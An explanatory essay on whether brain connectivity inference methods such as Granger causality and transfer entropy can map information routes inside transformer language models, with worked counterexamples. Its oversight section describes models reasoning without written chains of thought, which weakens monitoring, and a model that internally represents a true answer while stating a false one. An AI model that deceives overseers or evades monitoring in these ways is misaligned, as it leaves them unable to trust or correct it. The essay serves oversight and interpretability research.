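# Can brain connectivity inference methods reliably trace information routing inside neural networks?

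## The methods, the transformer and the question

Brain connectivity inference is the attempt to work out, from recordings of neural activity, which parts of a brain influence which others. The three main methods are Granger causality, which came from econometrics; transfer entropy, which came from information theory; and dynamic causal modelling, which was developed within brain imaging. Neuroscientists have long used all three and argued over when to believe the results.

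People who study large language models face a similar problem. These models are artificial neural networks, nearly all built on a design called the transformer, and they contain billions of numbers set by training rather than chosen by engineers. Anyone with a copy of a model can look up all of these numbers and still not know how the network gets from a question to an answer. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that neuroscientists, who have spent decades studying a system at least as complex, can offer both tools and warnings about pitfalls. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, list neuroscience methods among the possible aids to oversight, by which they mean being able to verify that an AI system works as intended. Neither argument settles whether connectivity methods, which were built to find influence between brain areas, could show how information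 travels between the layers of a transformer reliably enough for an overseer to act on the results.

### Inferring influence from recordings

Much of brain mapping is about where things happen, such as which patch of cortex responds to visual motion. In *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Friston (2009) pairs this with the question of how the specialised areas communicate. For instance, when a person pays attention to a picture, the brain's response to it changes. Knowing which areas are active does not show whether the change comes through top-down connections, driven by the task, or through bottom-up ones, driven by the stimulus.

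Researchers usually infer brain connectivity from recordings. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood supply across the brain every few seconds, and electrodes pick up electrical activity much faster. Stimulating one area and watching the rest would be more direct, but experimenters can do that only to a limited extent in people. Most studies therefore use observational methods, which analyze recorded activity without intervening in the system. Inferring structure from activity is hard. Cadotte, DeMarse and colleagues (2008), in *Causal Measures of Structure and Plasticity in Simulated and Living Neural Networks*, write that older statistics, such as plain correlation between electrodes, have had only modest success.

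"Connectivity" has three meanings in this literature. Anatomical connectivity is the physical wiring. The review *Electroencephalographic Biomarkers in Tinnitus* gives the example of direct projections between the hippocampus, a structure central to memory, and the prefrontal cortex. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activity of two parts, whether or not one influences the other. In the review's example, activity in the hippocampus and the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus becomes more strongly coupled while a person recalls something. Effective connectivity is the influence of one part on another.

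*Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* makes the general point that the brain's wiring limits the influence one area can have on another but does not determine it. The standard cautionary example is the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all its neurons and connections, but He and colleagues note that the map was not enough to explain the worm's behavior. A wiring diagram helps even less with such questions in larger brains, because reciprocal connections, many of them indirect, link every area to every other. According to Friston, researchers want to know whether a connection changes with the task.

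*Effective connectivity* (Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two ideas of a cause. Temporal precedence means that causes come before their effects, and physical influence means that changing a cause changes its effects. A researcher can test for precedence by checking whether one signal helps to predict another. To test for physical influence, the researcher has to set, remove or replace the activity of a part and then measure what changes elsewhere. The two tests can disagree, because fixing the activity of one part also cuts that part off from everything that would normally drive it.

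### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Granger causality is a prediction-based method. Let X and Y be two signals, such as the activity of two brain areas sampled at regular moments. X Granger-causes Y if adding X's past to Y's own past improves the prediction of Y. The comparison includes Y's past because most signals resemble their own recent values. Without it, we would credit X with information that Y's past already provides.

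In practice the researcher usually fits two linear regressions. One predicts the present value of Y from a fixed number of Y's earlier values. The other uses the same values plus some earlier values of X. Each regression leaves prediction errors, and the measure compares how widely the two sets of errors spread:

Granger causality from X to Y = ln (error variance without X's past ÷ error variance with X's past)

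If X's past does not improve the prediction, the two variances are equal and the logarithm is zero. The more X's past improves the prediction, the larger the logarithm. A researcher who has recorded a third signal can include its past in both regressions, so that the result measures only what X's past adds beyond what the third signal already supplies. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) describes a typical use, in which Bosman and colleagues analysed recordings from electrodes on the cortex of macaque monkeys. They found that bottom-up signals were most prominent in the fast gamma rhythm, while top-down influences dominated in the slower beta rhythm.

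Transfer entropy asks the same question in terms of uncertainty. The usual information-theoretic measure of dependence is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It has no direction, since X tells as much about Y as Y tells about X. Adding a time delay gives it a direction of sorts, but Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, objected that the delayed version still cannot tell information that two systems exchange from information they share through a common history or a common input. Schreiber's remedy was to condition on the receiver's own past:

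Transfer entropy from X to Y = I(Y now; X past | Y past)

Here I stands for mutual information and the vertical bar means "given". The quantity equals the uncertainty about Y's present value given Y's past, minus the uncertainty given the pasts of both X and Y. It is zero exactly when X's past adds no information about Y's present beyond what Y's past provides. The definition does not assume a regression model or a linear relationship.

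Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that transfer entropy is half of Granger causality when the signals have a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The entropy of a Gaussian variable, which is the standard measure of its uncertainty, equals half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant. Transfer entropy is the difference between two such entropies, so the constants cancel, leaving half the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances. Granger causality is the logarithm of the same ratio. Natural logarithms give transfer entropy in nats. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses the same formula with base-2 logarithms, which give it in bits.

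A small system makes the numbers concrete. At every moment X is a fresh Gaussian draw with mean zero and variance 1, unrelated to its earlier values. Y follows the rule

Y(t) = 0.5 X(t−1) + noise

where the noise is a fresh Gaussian draw too, also of variance 1 and independent of X. Y's own past is no help in predicting Y, because each value of Y rests on two draws that never recur. A forecaster who knows only Y's past can do no better than guess zero every time, and the error variance is the whole variance of Y: 0.5² × 1 + 1 = 1.25. A forecaster who also knows X(t−1) can allow for half of it, which leaves only the noise, with variance 1. Granger causality from X to Y is therefore ln 1.25 = 0.223. Transfer entropy is half that, 0.112 nats, or 0.161 bits. From Y to X both are zero, since nothing in the past predicts a fresh draw.

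These figures measure how much X helps to predict Y, not how strongly X affects Y. If the variance of the noise rises from 1 to 4 and the rule stays the same, one extra unit of X still moves Y by half a unit, yet Granger causality drops to ln (4.25 ÷ 4) = 0.061. An experimenter who set X by hand and averaged over enough trials would find the same 0.5 in both versions. Barnett and colleagues state that only perturbing a system and observing the consequences can identify its physical causes unambiguously. Friston goes further and calls it a mistake to interpret Granger causality as a directed causal influence at all, though he helped to invent the rival method. Because both measures quantify prediction, Friston and colleagues class them as directed functional connectivity rather than effective connectivity.

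Outside the Gaussian case, the two measures can give different results. If Y depended on the square of X, transfer entropy would be positive, but a linear regression would find no effect because large positive and large negative values of X would affect Y in the same way. Transfer entropy's generality makes it harder to test and estimate. Barnett and colleagues point out that Granger causality estimates can be tested for significance because their behavior in large samples is known when there is no real effect, but they knew of no comparable general result for transfer entropy. Crude estimates of transfer entropy, which sort the data into bins and count, often fail to converge on the right value.

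Dynamic causal modelling (DCM) starts with a hypothesis about what produced the data. The researcher writes equations for how hidden neural activity in each area drives activity in the others, adds a second set for how that activity produces the measured signal, and fits both to the recordings. Usually the researcher compares several candidate wiring diagrams by their model evidence, which is the probability of the recorded data under each model. This score favours accurate explanations and penalises needless complexity. The coupling strengths in the winning model are the estimate of effective connectivity. The model can also include regions that nobody recorded. In a study of anaesthesia by Boly and colleagues, which Friston and colleagues describe, a model with an unrecorded source in the thalamus, deep in the brain, did better than models built from the cortical recordings alone. However,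 the comparison can only rank the models that the researcher includes, and neuroscientists have long disputed how far its results can be trusted.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the network looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. A large model has dozens of layers. After the last one, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

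Each layer has two kinds of working part. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, with the weights adding up to one. It then takes a weighted average of information from those positions and adds the result to the residual stream where it is working. An MLP block (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome back. In the common arrangement, then:

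vector after a layer = vector before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Suppose a model continues the text "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" with "Paris". One possible explanation is that an MLP block in an early layer adds a representation of Paris to the residual stream at the position of "Tower". A head in a later layer, working at the position of "of", then puts most of its attention weight on "Tower" and copies that information across, and the final step turns it into a high score for "Paris". In this explanation, the information follows a route, which is a path of components through which information actually passes to affect a later component or the output. A component is whatever part the researcher treats as one node, such as a head, an MLP block or a learned feature (a pattern of activity that stands for a recognisable concept).

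Other explanations would fit the same sentence and the same answer, and the wiring diagram does little to narrow them down. Every component adds to a shared stream that every later component reads from, so nearly every component has a physical path to nearly every later one. The brain's dense reciprocal wiring creates a similar difficulty. A modest model with 32 layers of 32 heads each has 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting the MLP blocks or longer chains. The anatomical connectivity is perfectly known and nearly complete, but which connections carry information that matters on a given input remains an open question.

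### Present, travelled, needed

Statements about information in a network come in three strengths, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that information is present at a component. Researchers usually establish this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact off the component's activations. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared a model's answers with and without a hint in the input, and tried several ways of detecting when the model had relied on the hint. Probes on the activations at the answer token performed most consistently. Those activations therefore contained information about whether the model had relied on the hint, but the probes do not show which heads brought that information there.

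That is a claim about the route, which also requires that the information passed through particular components and that something later responded to it. The remaining claim is that the output depends on a component, meaning that the answer would have been different if the component had done something else. Researchers test this with interventions such as ablation, which removes the component's output, or activation patching, which replaces its activation with the value from another input.

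Any of these can hold without the others. A probe may be able to decode a fact from the residual stream even though no later component uses it. Two heads may each carry the word "Paris" to the final position, yet removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Dependence can also occur without any information. If an MLP block adds the same vector whatever the input, its output contains no information about the text, and transfer entropy from it to any later component is zero. Setting that output to zero may still make the model produce nonsense, because everything downstream developed in training with the constant in place.

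Granger causality and transfer entropy do not exactly match any of the three. They go beyond presence because they test whether one part's activity helps predict another's, beyond what the second part's own past predicts. But one part can help predict another without carrying information to it, and neither measure involves changing anything to see how the output responds. Inferring a route from a high score therefore requires further assumptions, which may hold in a transformer, in a brain, or in neither.

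### Why overseers want routes

Overseers have so far had an easier source of evidence in the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many current models write out as text before they answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so part of the route from question to answer runs through text that a person or a monitoring model can read.

A model's written chain of thought is becoming a weaker source of information about its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without a written chain of thought, and that some changes to architecture also improve this ability. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. The UK AI Security Institute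 (AISI) reached a similar view in December 2026 from its own tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had anticipated. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models in the tests had managed at most problems that would take about 6 minutes.

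A monitor can also watch what a model does, or look at its activations. Watching actions alone may reveal a problem too late, and the actions may look harmless until the last step. Activations are available whether or not the model writes anything, and a map of routes would help there because finding a representation doesn't show how the model uses it. He and colleagues discuss the case of deception, where a probe might find that a model represents the true answer to a question while it states a false one. The overseer has a serious problem if that representation fed into the choice of the false answer, and a different, probably smaller one if it went unused while the model repeated a common error. Interventions can help distinguish these cases, but each needs at least one extra run of the model, and even the modest example above has half a million pairs of heads. An observational method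 would need only recordings of runs that happen anyway.

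## What the mathematics of Granger causality and transfer entropy guarantees

If a researcher records every signal without noise, and for long enough to know all the probabilities exactly, a transfer entropy above zero from X to Y proves that adding X's past to Y's own past improves the prediction of Y's next state. Concluding that information moved from X to Y requires further assumptions, which fail in some very simple systems. Noise and short recordings cause additional errors, but the failures described below occur even with perfect data.

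### A common driver with a head start

Let D be a source that tosses a fair coin at every step. X copies the result after one step and Y copies it after two:

X(t) = D(t−1)

Y(t) = D(t−2)

Each coin toss reaches X first and Y one step later, so Y's next value always equals X's present value. Y's past contains only earlier tosses, which don't help predict this one. Transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a two-state signal. But nothing connects X to Y, so setting X by hand would not change Y.

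Schreiber conditioned on the receiver's past partly to remove the effect of common inputs, and sometimes this works. *Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two signals that flip between 0 and 1 in step. X's last value predicts Y's next value perfectly, but so does Y's own last value, so transfer entropy is correctly zero. Conditioning on Y's past can remove shared information only after that information has reached Y, and in the coin-toss system, Y's past doesn't yet contain the toss that matters.

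If the researcher has also recorded D, conditioning on D's past reduces the score from X to Y to zero, provided it goes back far enough. Conditioning on only the latest toss, D(t−1), leaves the score at 1 bit.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, found a similar false link in a cellular automaton, a row of on-off cells that all update together by a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depended only on its own state and its two immediate neighbours' states. Transfer entropy from a cell two places away was still positive because that cell's state correlated with that of a real cause. Lizier and Prokopenko could remove the false link by conditioning on the immediate neighbours because they already knew these were real causes.

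### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or operation (XOR) gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, use it to show that transfer entropy can be positive when X alone carries no information about Y's next state. X is a fresh fair coin toss at every step, Y starts from a fair coin toss of its own, and from then on

Y(t) = X(t−1) XOR Y(t−1)

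This gives four equally likely cases:

| X(t−1) | Y(t−1) | Y(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither X's previous state nor Y's previous state alone predicts Y's next state better than even odds, but together they determine it. Transfer entropy takes Y's past as given, so adding X's past removes all the remaining uncertainty, and the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit.

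James and colleagues count information as flowing from X only if its cause lies solely in X's past. They point out that if we start from X's past instead, adding Y's past removes the same bit of uncertainty, so there is no more reason to credit the bit to X than to Y.

The score correctly indicates that X influences Y, since flipping X by hand always flips Y's next state. But this influence does not mean that Y now holds X's bit. A probe trained to read X's last value from Y's new state would do no better than chance unless it also had Y's previous state.

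A variation with three signals produces the opposite error. X and Y are independent coin tosses, and Z is the XOR of their previous values. The transfer entropy from each input to Z is zero, although together they determine Z completely. A map of pairwise scores would therefore show three unconnected nodes. Conditioning each score on the other input raises both to 1 bit, which reveals the links, but the scores then add up to 2 bits when Z can hold only 1. James and colleagues attribute the problem to network maps in which every link joins just two nodes. They chose XOR for its simplicity and note that similar failures occur in Gaussian systems, where transfer entropy and Granger causality are equivalent.

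### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, developed a framework that explains these results. Partial information decomposition divides what two sources reveal about a target into four parts. Each source may have unique information, which the other lacks. The sources may also share information (redundancy) or provide some only in combination (synergy). Then:

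both sources together = unique to 1 + unique to 2 + redundancy + synergy

source 1 alone = unique to 1 + redundancy

source 1, given source 2 = unique to 1 + synergy

The last line is the first minus everything that source 2 reveals alone. If source 1 is X's past, source 2 is Y's past and the target is Y's present state, the last line is transfer entropy:

transfer entropy from X to Y = unique information in X's past + synergy between the two pasts

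Conditioning on Y's past removes redundancy, as Schreiber intended, but also adds synergy. In the two-signal XOR system, the whole bit of transfer entropy is synergy. James and colleagues suggest that the unique part might measure flow, if someone could compute it accurately. That would solve the XOR case but not the common-driver case, where the whole bit is unique to X's past relative to Y's past.

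The parts are difficult to measure separately because standard information theory gives only three quantities (what each source reveals alone and what they reveal together) for four unknowns. Researchers therefore need to define one of the parts, and Williams and Beer define redundancy. For each outcome of the target, they calculate how much each source reduces the surprise of that outcome and take the smaller figure. Redundancy is the average of these smaller figures across all outcomes.

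For instance, let the target be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Source 1 shows only whether it is 2, and source 2 only whether it is 1. When the target is 0, each source rules out one of three possibilities, which provides log₂ 3 − log₂ 2 = 0.585 bits. When the target is 1 or 2, one source identifies it, providing 1.585 bits, while the other again provides 0.585. The smaller amount is 0.585 bits for every target value, so that is the redundancy. Each source alone provides 0.918 bits on average, of which 0.333 is unique. Together the sources provide 1.585 bits, and the 0.333 left after subtracting the redundancy and both unique amounts is synergy.

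The example also shows a weakness in the definition. When the target is 0, source 1 rules out the value 2 and source 2 rules out the value 1. These are different facts, but the definition counts them as redundant because they provide the same amount of information. Other researchers have proposed rival definitions, and the choice between them can reverse the result. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) describes a system in which one definition makes all the transfer entropy unique information and another makes all of it synergy. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) that one prominent two-source decomposition cannot extend to more sources within Williams and Beer's scheme without some parts becoming negative.

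The field still has no agreed definition of unique information and synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026) write in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that some of the properties researchers want from a definition are mutually incompatible, and that the full decomposition becomes intractable for six or more variables. Transfer entropy always equals unique information plus synergy, but the share of each in a given score usually depends on the definition.

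Synergy also appears in real recordings. In *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011), Williams and Beer applied their decomposition to the heart rate and breathing of a patient with sleep apnoea. The unique part of the transfer entropy was consistent with zero in both directions, so the transfer entropy came from synergy. The information that heart rate provided about the next breath depended on how full the chest was.

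### Redundant sources

Suppose A is a fair coin toss at every step, B always equals A, and Y copies A's previous value while ignoring B. Transfer entropy to Y is 1 bit from A and 1 bit from B, but the link from B is false. Conditioning each score on the other source can't identify the false link. It reduces both scores to zero, because A and B are identical and neither adds information once the other is known. The resulting map shows no input to Y, although A determines Y completely.

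Williams and Beer analysed a system of this kind and concluded that observation alone cannot establish which source drives the target, or whether both do. An intervention could, because Y would change if A were set by hand but not if B were.

Perfect data would reveal the true source if the copy were even slightly imperfect. If B differed from A at random in one step out of a hundred, the score from A given B would be 0.08 bits and the score from B given A would still be zero. But 0.08 bits is less than a tenth of A's unconditioned score and would be easy to miss in a real recording.

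It is hard to decide how many other signals to condition on, because leaving out a common driver can create a false link, while including a redundant copy of a signal can erase a true one. For example, if two attention heads both carried "Paris" to the final position, each could get a conditional score of zero because the other provides the same information.

### What transfer entropy was meant to measure

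Defenders of transfer entropy reply that it was never a measure of causal effect. Lizier and Prokopenko say it measures "predictive transfer". They use a separate measure for causal effect, developed by Ay and Polani, which is based on imposing values on the source.

In Lizier and Prokopenko's cellular automaton, transfer entropy and the interventional measure differ widely. Most of the row of cells settles into a repeating background pattern, and small disturbances called gliders travel across it. In the background, transfer entropy is almost zero because each cell's past already predicts its future. The interventional measure is high there because changing a neighbour would change the cell. Around a glider, transfer entropy is high in the direction of travel, while the interventional measure is no higher than in the background. Averaged over the automaton, the flow one cell to the right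 was 0.080 bits by ordinary transfer entropy and 0.523 bits by the interventional measure. Lizier and Prokopenko consider both figures correct because the two measures quantify different things.

They would therefore blame the false link from a distant cell on a misuse of transfer entropy rather than on the measure itself. They advise establishing the causes first, by intervention where possible, and only then using transfer entropy to study what passes between them. When intervention is impossible, they suggest conditioning on all the target's other direct causes and including only as much of the target's own history as directly affects its next state. In the automaton, this gave 0.521 bits, almost the same as the interventional figure.

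But someone searching for connections doesn't yet know the other causes. The recordings also have to include the circumstances in which a cause has its effect. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only when something flammable is nearby. If that combination never occurs in the data, transfer entropy cannot reveal the link.

Some neuroscientists find the synergy in transfer entropy useful. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) uses the decomposition to separate signs that a brain area is computing a "generalized prediction error" from signs that it is passing on predictable information. Directed information, a close relative of transfer entropy, is well established in communications engineering for problems where the sender is already known. Its main application, according to Tsur, Sabag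 and colleagues in *Directed Information* (2026), is to characterise how much information channels with feedback and memory can carry.

James and colleagues accept part of this defence. They don't object to transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty, only to treating it as a mechanism by which information moves. In *Modes of Information Flow*, James and a partly different group attribute the problem to the assumption that information flow is a single thing. They define "intrinsic" flow by a cryptographic test in which one party sees only X's past, another sees only Y's present, and the two must agree on a secret that an eavesdropper who knows the past of everything else cannot learn. In practice they calculate an upper limit on this flow. The limit is zero for the two-signal XOR system, as they intended, but it is still 1 bit for the coin-toss system if nobody has recorded D, because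 the eavesdropper then cannot use that driver.

### Feedback can reverse the apparent direction

Many brain areas influence each other. According to *Directions of information flow and Granger Causality* (2017), neuroscientists commonly compute Granger causality both ways and infer that information flows in the direction with the larger score. Venkatesh and Grover (2015), in *Is the direction of greater Granger causal influence the same as the...*, showed that this can give the wrong answer even when both scores are exactly right.

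Their counterexample comes from a 1966 communication scheme by Schalkwijk and Kailath. A sender wants to convey a number over a noisy link, and a cleaner link runs back from the receiver. After each transmission, the receiver returns its current estimate of the number. The sender subtracts that estimate from the true number and transmits the error, which the receiver uses to improve the estimate.

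The sender and receiver each choose their next signal based on what the other has just sent. Because the link from receiver to sender is less noisy, the receiver's estimates predict the sender's transmissions better than the transmissions predict the estimates. Granger causality is therefore larger from receiver to sender, even though the number travels from sender to receiver. Venkatesh and Grover compare this to the game of Twenty Questions, in which one player knows the object but the other player's questions drive the conversation. The result also holds in a version where the number drifts over time. The signals in that version are Gaussian, so transfer entropy is half of Granger causality and is also larger from receiver to sender.

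Both influences in this system are real, but Granger causality measures how well the signals predict each other, regardless of what information they carry. It doesn't show where one particular number was going, which is what the researcher wanted to know.

### Following a named message

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, therefore start by specifying the message. In their model, nodes send signals along edges at discrete steps, and a node's memory counts as a signal to itself. Each node's output depends on its inputs and possibly on its own randomness. The message, M, enters at the start. In a brain experiment, M might be which of two pictures the person sees.

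They require that if no edge carries information about the message M at one step, no edge carries any at a later step. The obvious definition, under which an edge carries information about M if its signal depends statistically on M, fails this requirement. Suppose M and N are independent fair bits, and one edge carries M XOR N while another carries N. Neither signal alone depends on M, so under this definition no edge carries information about M at that step. But a node that receives both signals can XOR them to recover M and send it on, so a later edge does carry information about M.

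Conditioning solves this case, because M XOR N reveals M to anyone who knows N. But the choice of what to condition on matters. One other edge is too few if the sender has scrambled M with two random bits. All the other edges are too many if one of them carries a duplicate of M XOR N, since the redundant copies then cancel each other's scores. Venkatesh and colleagues settle on a definition that allows any selection. An edge has M-information flow if

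I(M; signal on the edge | signals on S) > 0

for at least one set S of other edges at the same step. S may also be empty.

Under this definition, the edge carrying N also has M-information flow, although N was not computed from M. No observational method limited to the signals at that step could avoid this, because N and M XOR N are statistically interchangeable. Each is a fair bit that is independent of M and reveals M when combined with the other. The authors call the node that generated N an orphan because M-information flows out of it but not into it.

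The definition guarantees that whenever a node's output depends on M, an unbroken path of edges with M-information flow leads to that node from a point where M entered. If there were no such path, we could draw a boundary between the input and the node such that no edge crossing it had M-information flow. The first nodes beyond the boundary would receive only signals that are independent of M, even when taken together, and their own randomness is also independent of M. Their outputs would therefore be independent of M. The same argument would apply at every later step, so the node's output could not depend on M.

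The guarantee requires noiseless recordings of every edge. Without a recording of the edge carrying N, the signal M XOR N looks like noise, which leaves a gap in the traced path of information about M. Sometimes a missing node can be detected because the recorded signals at one step contain information about M that was absent at the step before. But a hidden node may go undetected if its information duplicates what the recorded nodes carry, even if the output depends on it.

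Testing the definition also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sets S grows exponentially. In a layer of 32 attention heads, the test would have to check 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, sets of other heads for each head.

Even with complete data, an unbroken path is not necessarily a route the network uses. If a node receives copies of M on two edges but uses only one, both edges still have M-information flow.

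### Flow without effect, and effect without flow

In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021), Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues adapted the measure to artificial neural networks and gave two counterexamples to the idea that it predicts the effects of interventions. They assigned flow to each unit's activation, which goes along all the unit's outgoing connections, and defined the size of the flow as the maximum over all sets S.

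In one counterexample, a unit's activation carries a lot of information about M, but all its outgoing weights are zero. Removing the unit therefore has no effect on the output, however large its M-information flow. The paper also defines a version of this measure for individual connections, which multiplies the flow by the size of the weight and so gives zero here.

The other counterexample is a gate. A unit in the next layer adds the message M, which is 0 or 1, to the activation W of a gating unit, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. When W is 0, the output equals M. When W is −2, the sum is always negative, so the output is zero and M is blocked. W is independent of M and has no M-information flow, yet removing the gating unit fixes W at 0, so the output always equals M.

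Transfer entropy would detect this gate. If M and W are drawn independently at every step, with both values of each equally likely, transfer entropy to the output is 0.31 bits from each. The scores alone would therefore not be enough to tell which unit supplies the message and which controls its passage. Specifying the message identifies the unit that supplies it but leaves out the one that controls its passage.

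Observational data cannot in general predict the effects of interventions, so Venkatesh and colleagues tested M-information flow experimentally instead of trying to prove that it predicts them. They pruned small trained networks and found that removing connections with larger flows tended to have a larger effect.

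## What changes when layers take the place of time

Granger causality and transfer entropy both depend on each node's past, so a researcher applying them to a transformer first has to decide what counts as time. The time steps can be either successive layers or successive tokens.

### Depth as time

Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy*, a page in an online guide to testing explanations of transformers, treats layer depth as time. While a model processes a given text, influence runs only from earlier components to later ones, so researchers don't have to infer its direction by comparing scores. According to the guide, high scores in both directions are a sign of shared input, and in a transformer the backward score can't reflect real influence.

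When layers take the place of time, the receiver's past is hard to define. The guide's companion page, Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality*, predicts head j at one layer from head j at the layer before, then tests whether adding head i's activation from an earlier layer improves the prediction. This treats head j as persisting from layer to layer, as a brain area persists from one moment to the next. But a head belongs to a single layer and acts once per token. Head 5 of layer 11 and head 5 of layer 10 have separate weights and share only a number. Renumbering the heads in layer 10, and moving their weights to match, would not change what the model does, but it could change the Granger score because a different head would be used as the past.

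If we drop the past altogether, transfer entropy becomes ordinary mutual information between an earlier component and a later one. Two heads that read the same word from the residual stream would get a high score even if neither affected the other.

The residual stream does have a past, because the vector at each position carries over from layer to layer. A researcher could treat positions as nodes and compute transfer entropy from "Tower" to "of" across one layer, given the earlier vector at "of". In principle this would measure how much information attention moved between the two positions, but not which head moved it.

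Layer-by-layer data also differ from typical time series. In *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on inferring causes from time series, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) note that most methods are designed for a single set of series and commonly assume that the same causal rule holds at every moment. A transformer gives a series only a few dozen layers long, and the rule changes at every step because each layer has its own weights. The researcher therefore has to run the model on many texts to get samples and fit a separate regression for each pair of layers.

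### Tokens as time

When tokens are treated as time, each head produces a real time series. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues recorded the size of every head's output at each token of a 100-token response. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also compares heads or layers across tokens, with a one-token delay. These series look like brain recordings, but the timing of influence within them is different.

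Suppose head A in layer 5 writes to the residual stream and head B in layer 6 reads the result at the same position. Cause and effect then have the same time stamp. If B's output equals A's output at every token, B's past already contains everything in A's past, so the lagged transfer entropy from A to B is zero even though A determines B completely.

This problem also occurs in other fields. *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021), a survey of causal discovery, notes that Granger causality tends to fail when effects are simultaneous. Butler and colleagues say such effects are often a sign of sampling too slowly. A neuroscientist can sometimes sample faster, but in a transformer the only steps between one token and the next are the layers, so sampling faster means going back to treating depth as time.

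Some influence crosses tokens, because attention heads read from earlier positions, but the delay varies. In "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", the head at "of" reads from "Tower", five words earlier. In another sentence the gap might be one word or a thousand. A measure with a one-token delay would detect this transfer only if the same information were also present at "city".

A head's own past is also less meaningful here than it seems. A head in layer 6 reads what the input and the first five layers have written, at its own position and earlier ones. Its own output enters the stream only after that point, so the same head never reads it at a later token. The head can affect its own later input only through generated text, by influencing the choice of the next token, which then enters at the bottom of the network. When a model processes a fixed text, a head's output never affects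 what that head does later, and heads in the same layer do not influence one another at any delay. A positive lagged score between two heads of the same layer must then come from shared input or estimation error, so researchers can easily check maps of this kind by looking for such scores.

### Conditioning on the residual stream

The usual remedy for common drivers is to condition on every other variable that might matter. In a standard transformer, the residual stream contains all of that information. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the vectors at any one layer, taken at all positions, determine the model's output, regardless of how the model computed them.

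The proof follows the computation step by step and finds that attention heads and MLP blocks use nothing except the current vectors in the stream and fixed weights. If S stands for the stream entering layer 20 at all positions, every later activation is a function of S, and so

I(later component; earlier component | S) = 0

For an MLP block, S needs to include only the vector at the block's own position just before the block. For an attention head, S has to cover every position that the head can read. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the weaker assumption that flow between layers is "near-Markov", meaning that once we know one layer, the layer before it adds little information about the layer after it. If we know the middle layer's vectors at all positions, the earlier layer adds no information.

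Qasim and colleagues checked the property on two small models. They ran SmolLM2-135M on "What is the capital of Australia?" and on "What language is spoken in France?", then replaced the second run's residual stream at one layer with the first run's and continued the run. The output was "Canberra" for each of the 30 layers, and the output probabilities exactly matched those of the Australia run. The same held at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Since the result follows from the architecture, it should not depend on a model's training.

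A map that fully conditions on the residual stream S would have no links between components in different layers. Conditioning on an intermediate step is often useful, and James and colleagues see the ability to remove an indirect link from X to Y through Z as an advantage of conditional transfer entropy. But in a transformer, the residual stream is the intermediate step for every connection between layers. Suppose an MLP block in layer 5 writes "Paris" into the stream at "Tower" and a head in layer 20 copies it. The block's contribution stays in the stream until the head reads it, which is as direct a connection as the architecture allows, but the score given S is zero. The score from a head in layer 19 would also be zero, because S includes that head's output too.

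Conditioning on less of the stream brings back other problems, including redundancy. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher could subtract the MLP block's output and condition on the remainder. But the remainder still contains the information about the words "Eiffel Tower" that the block used to compute its answer. If the remainder determines the block's output, that output again adds no information. This redundancy results from the way the network computes rather than from coincidence.

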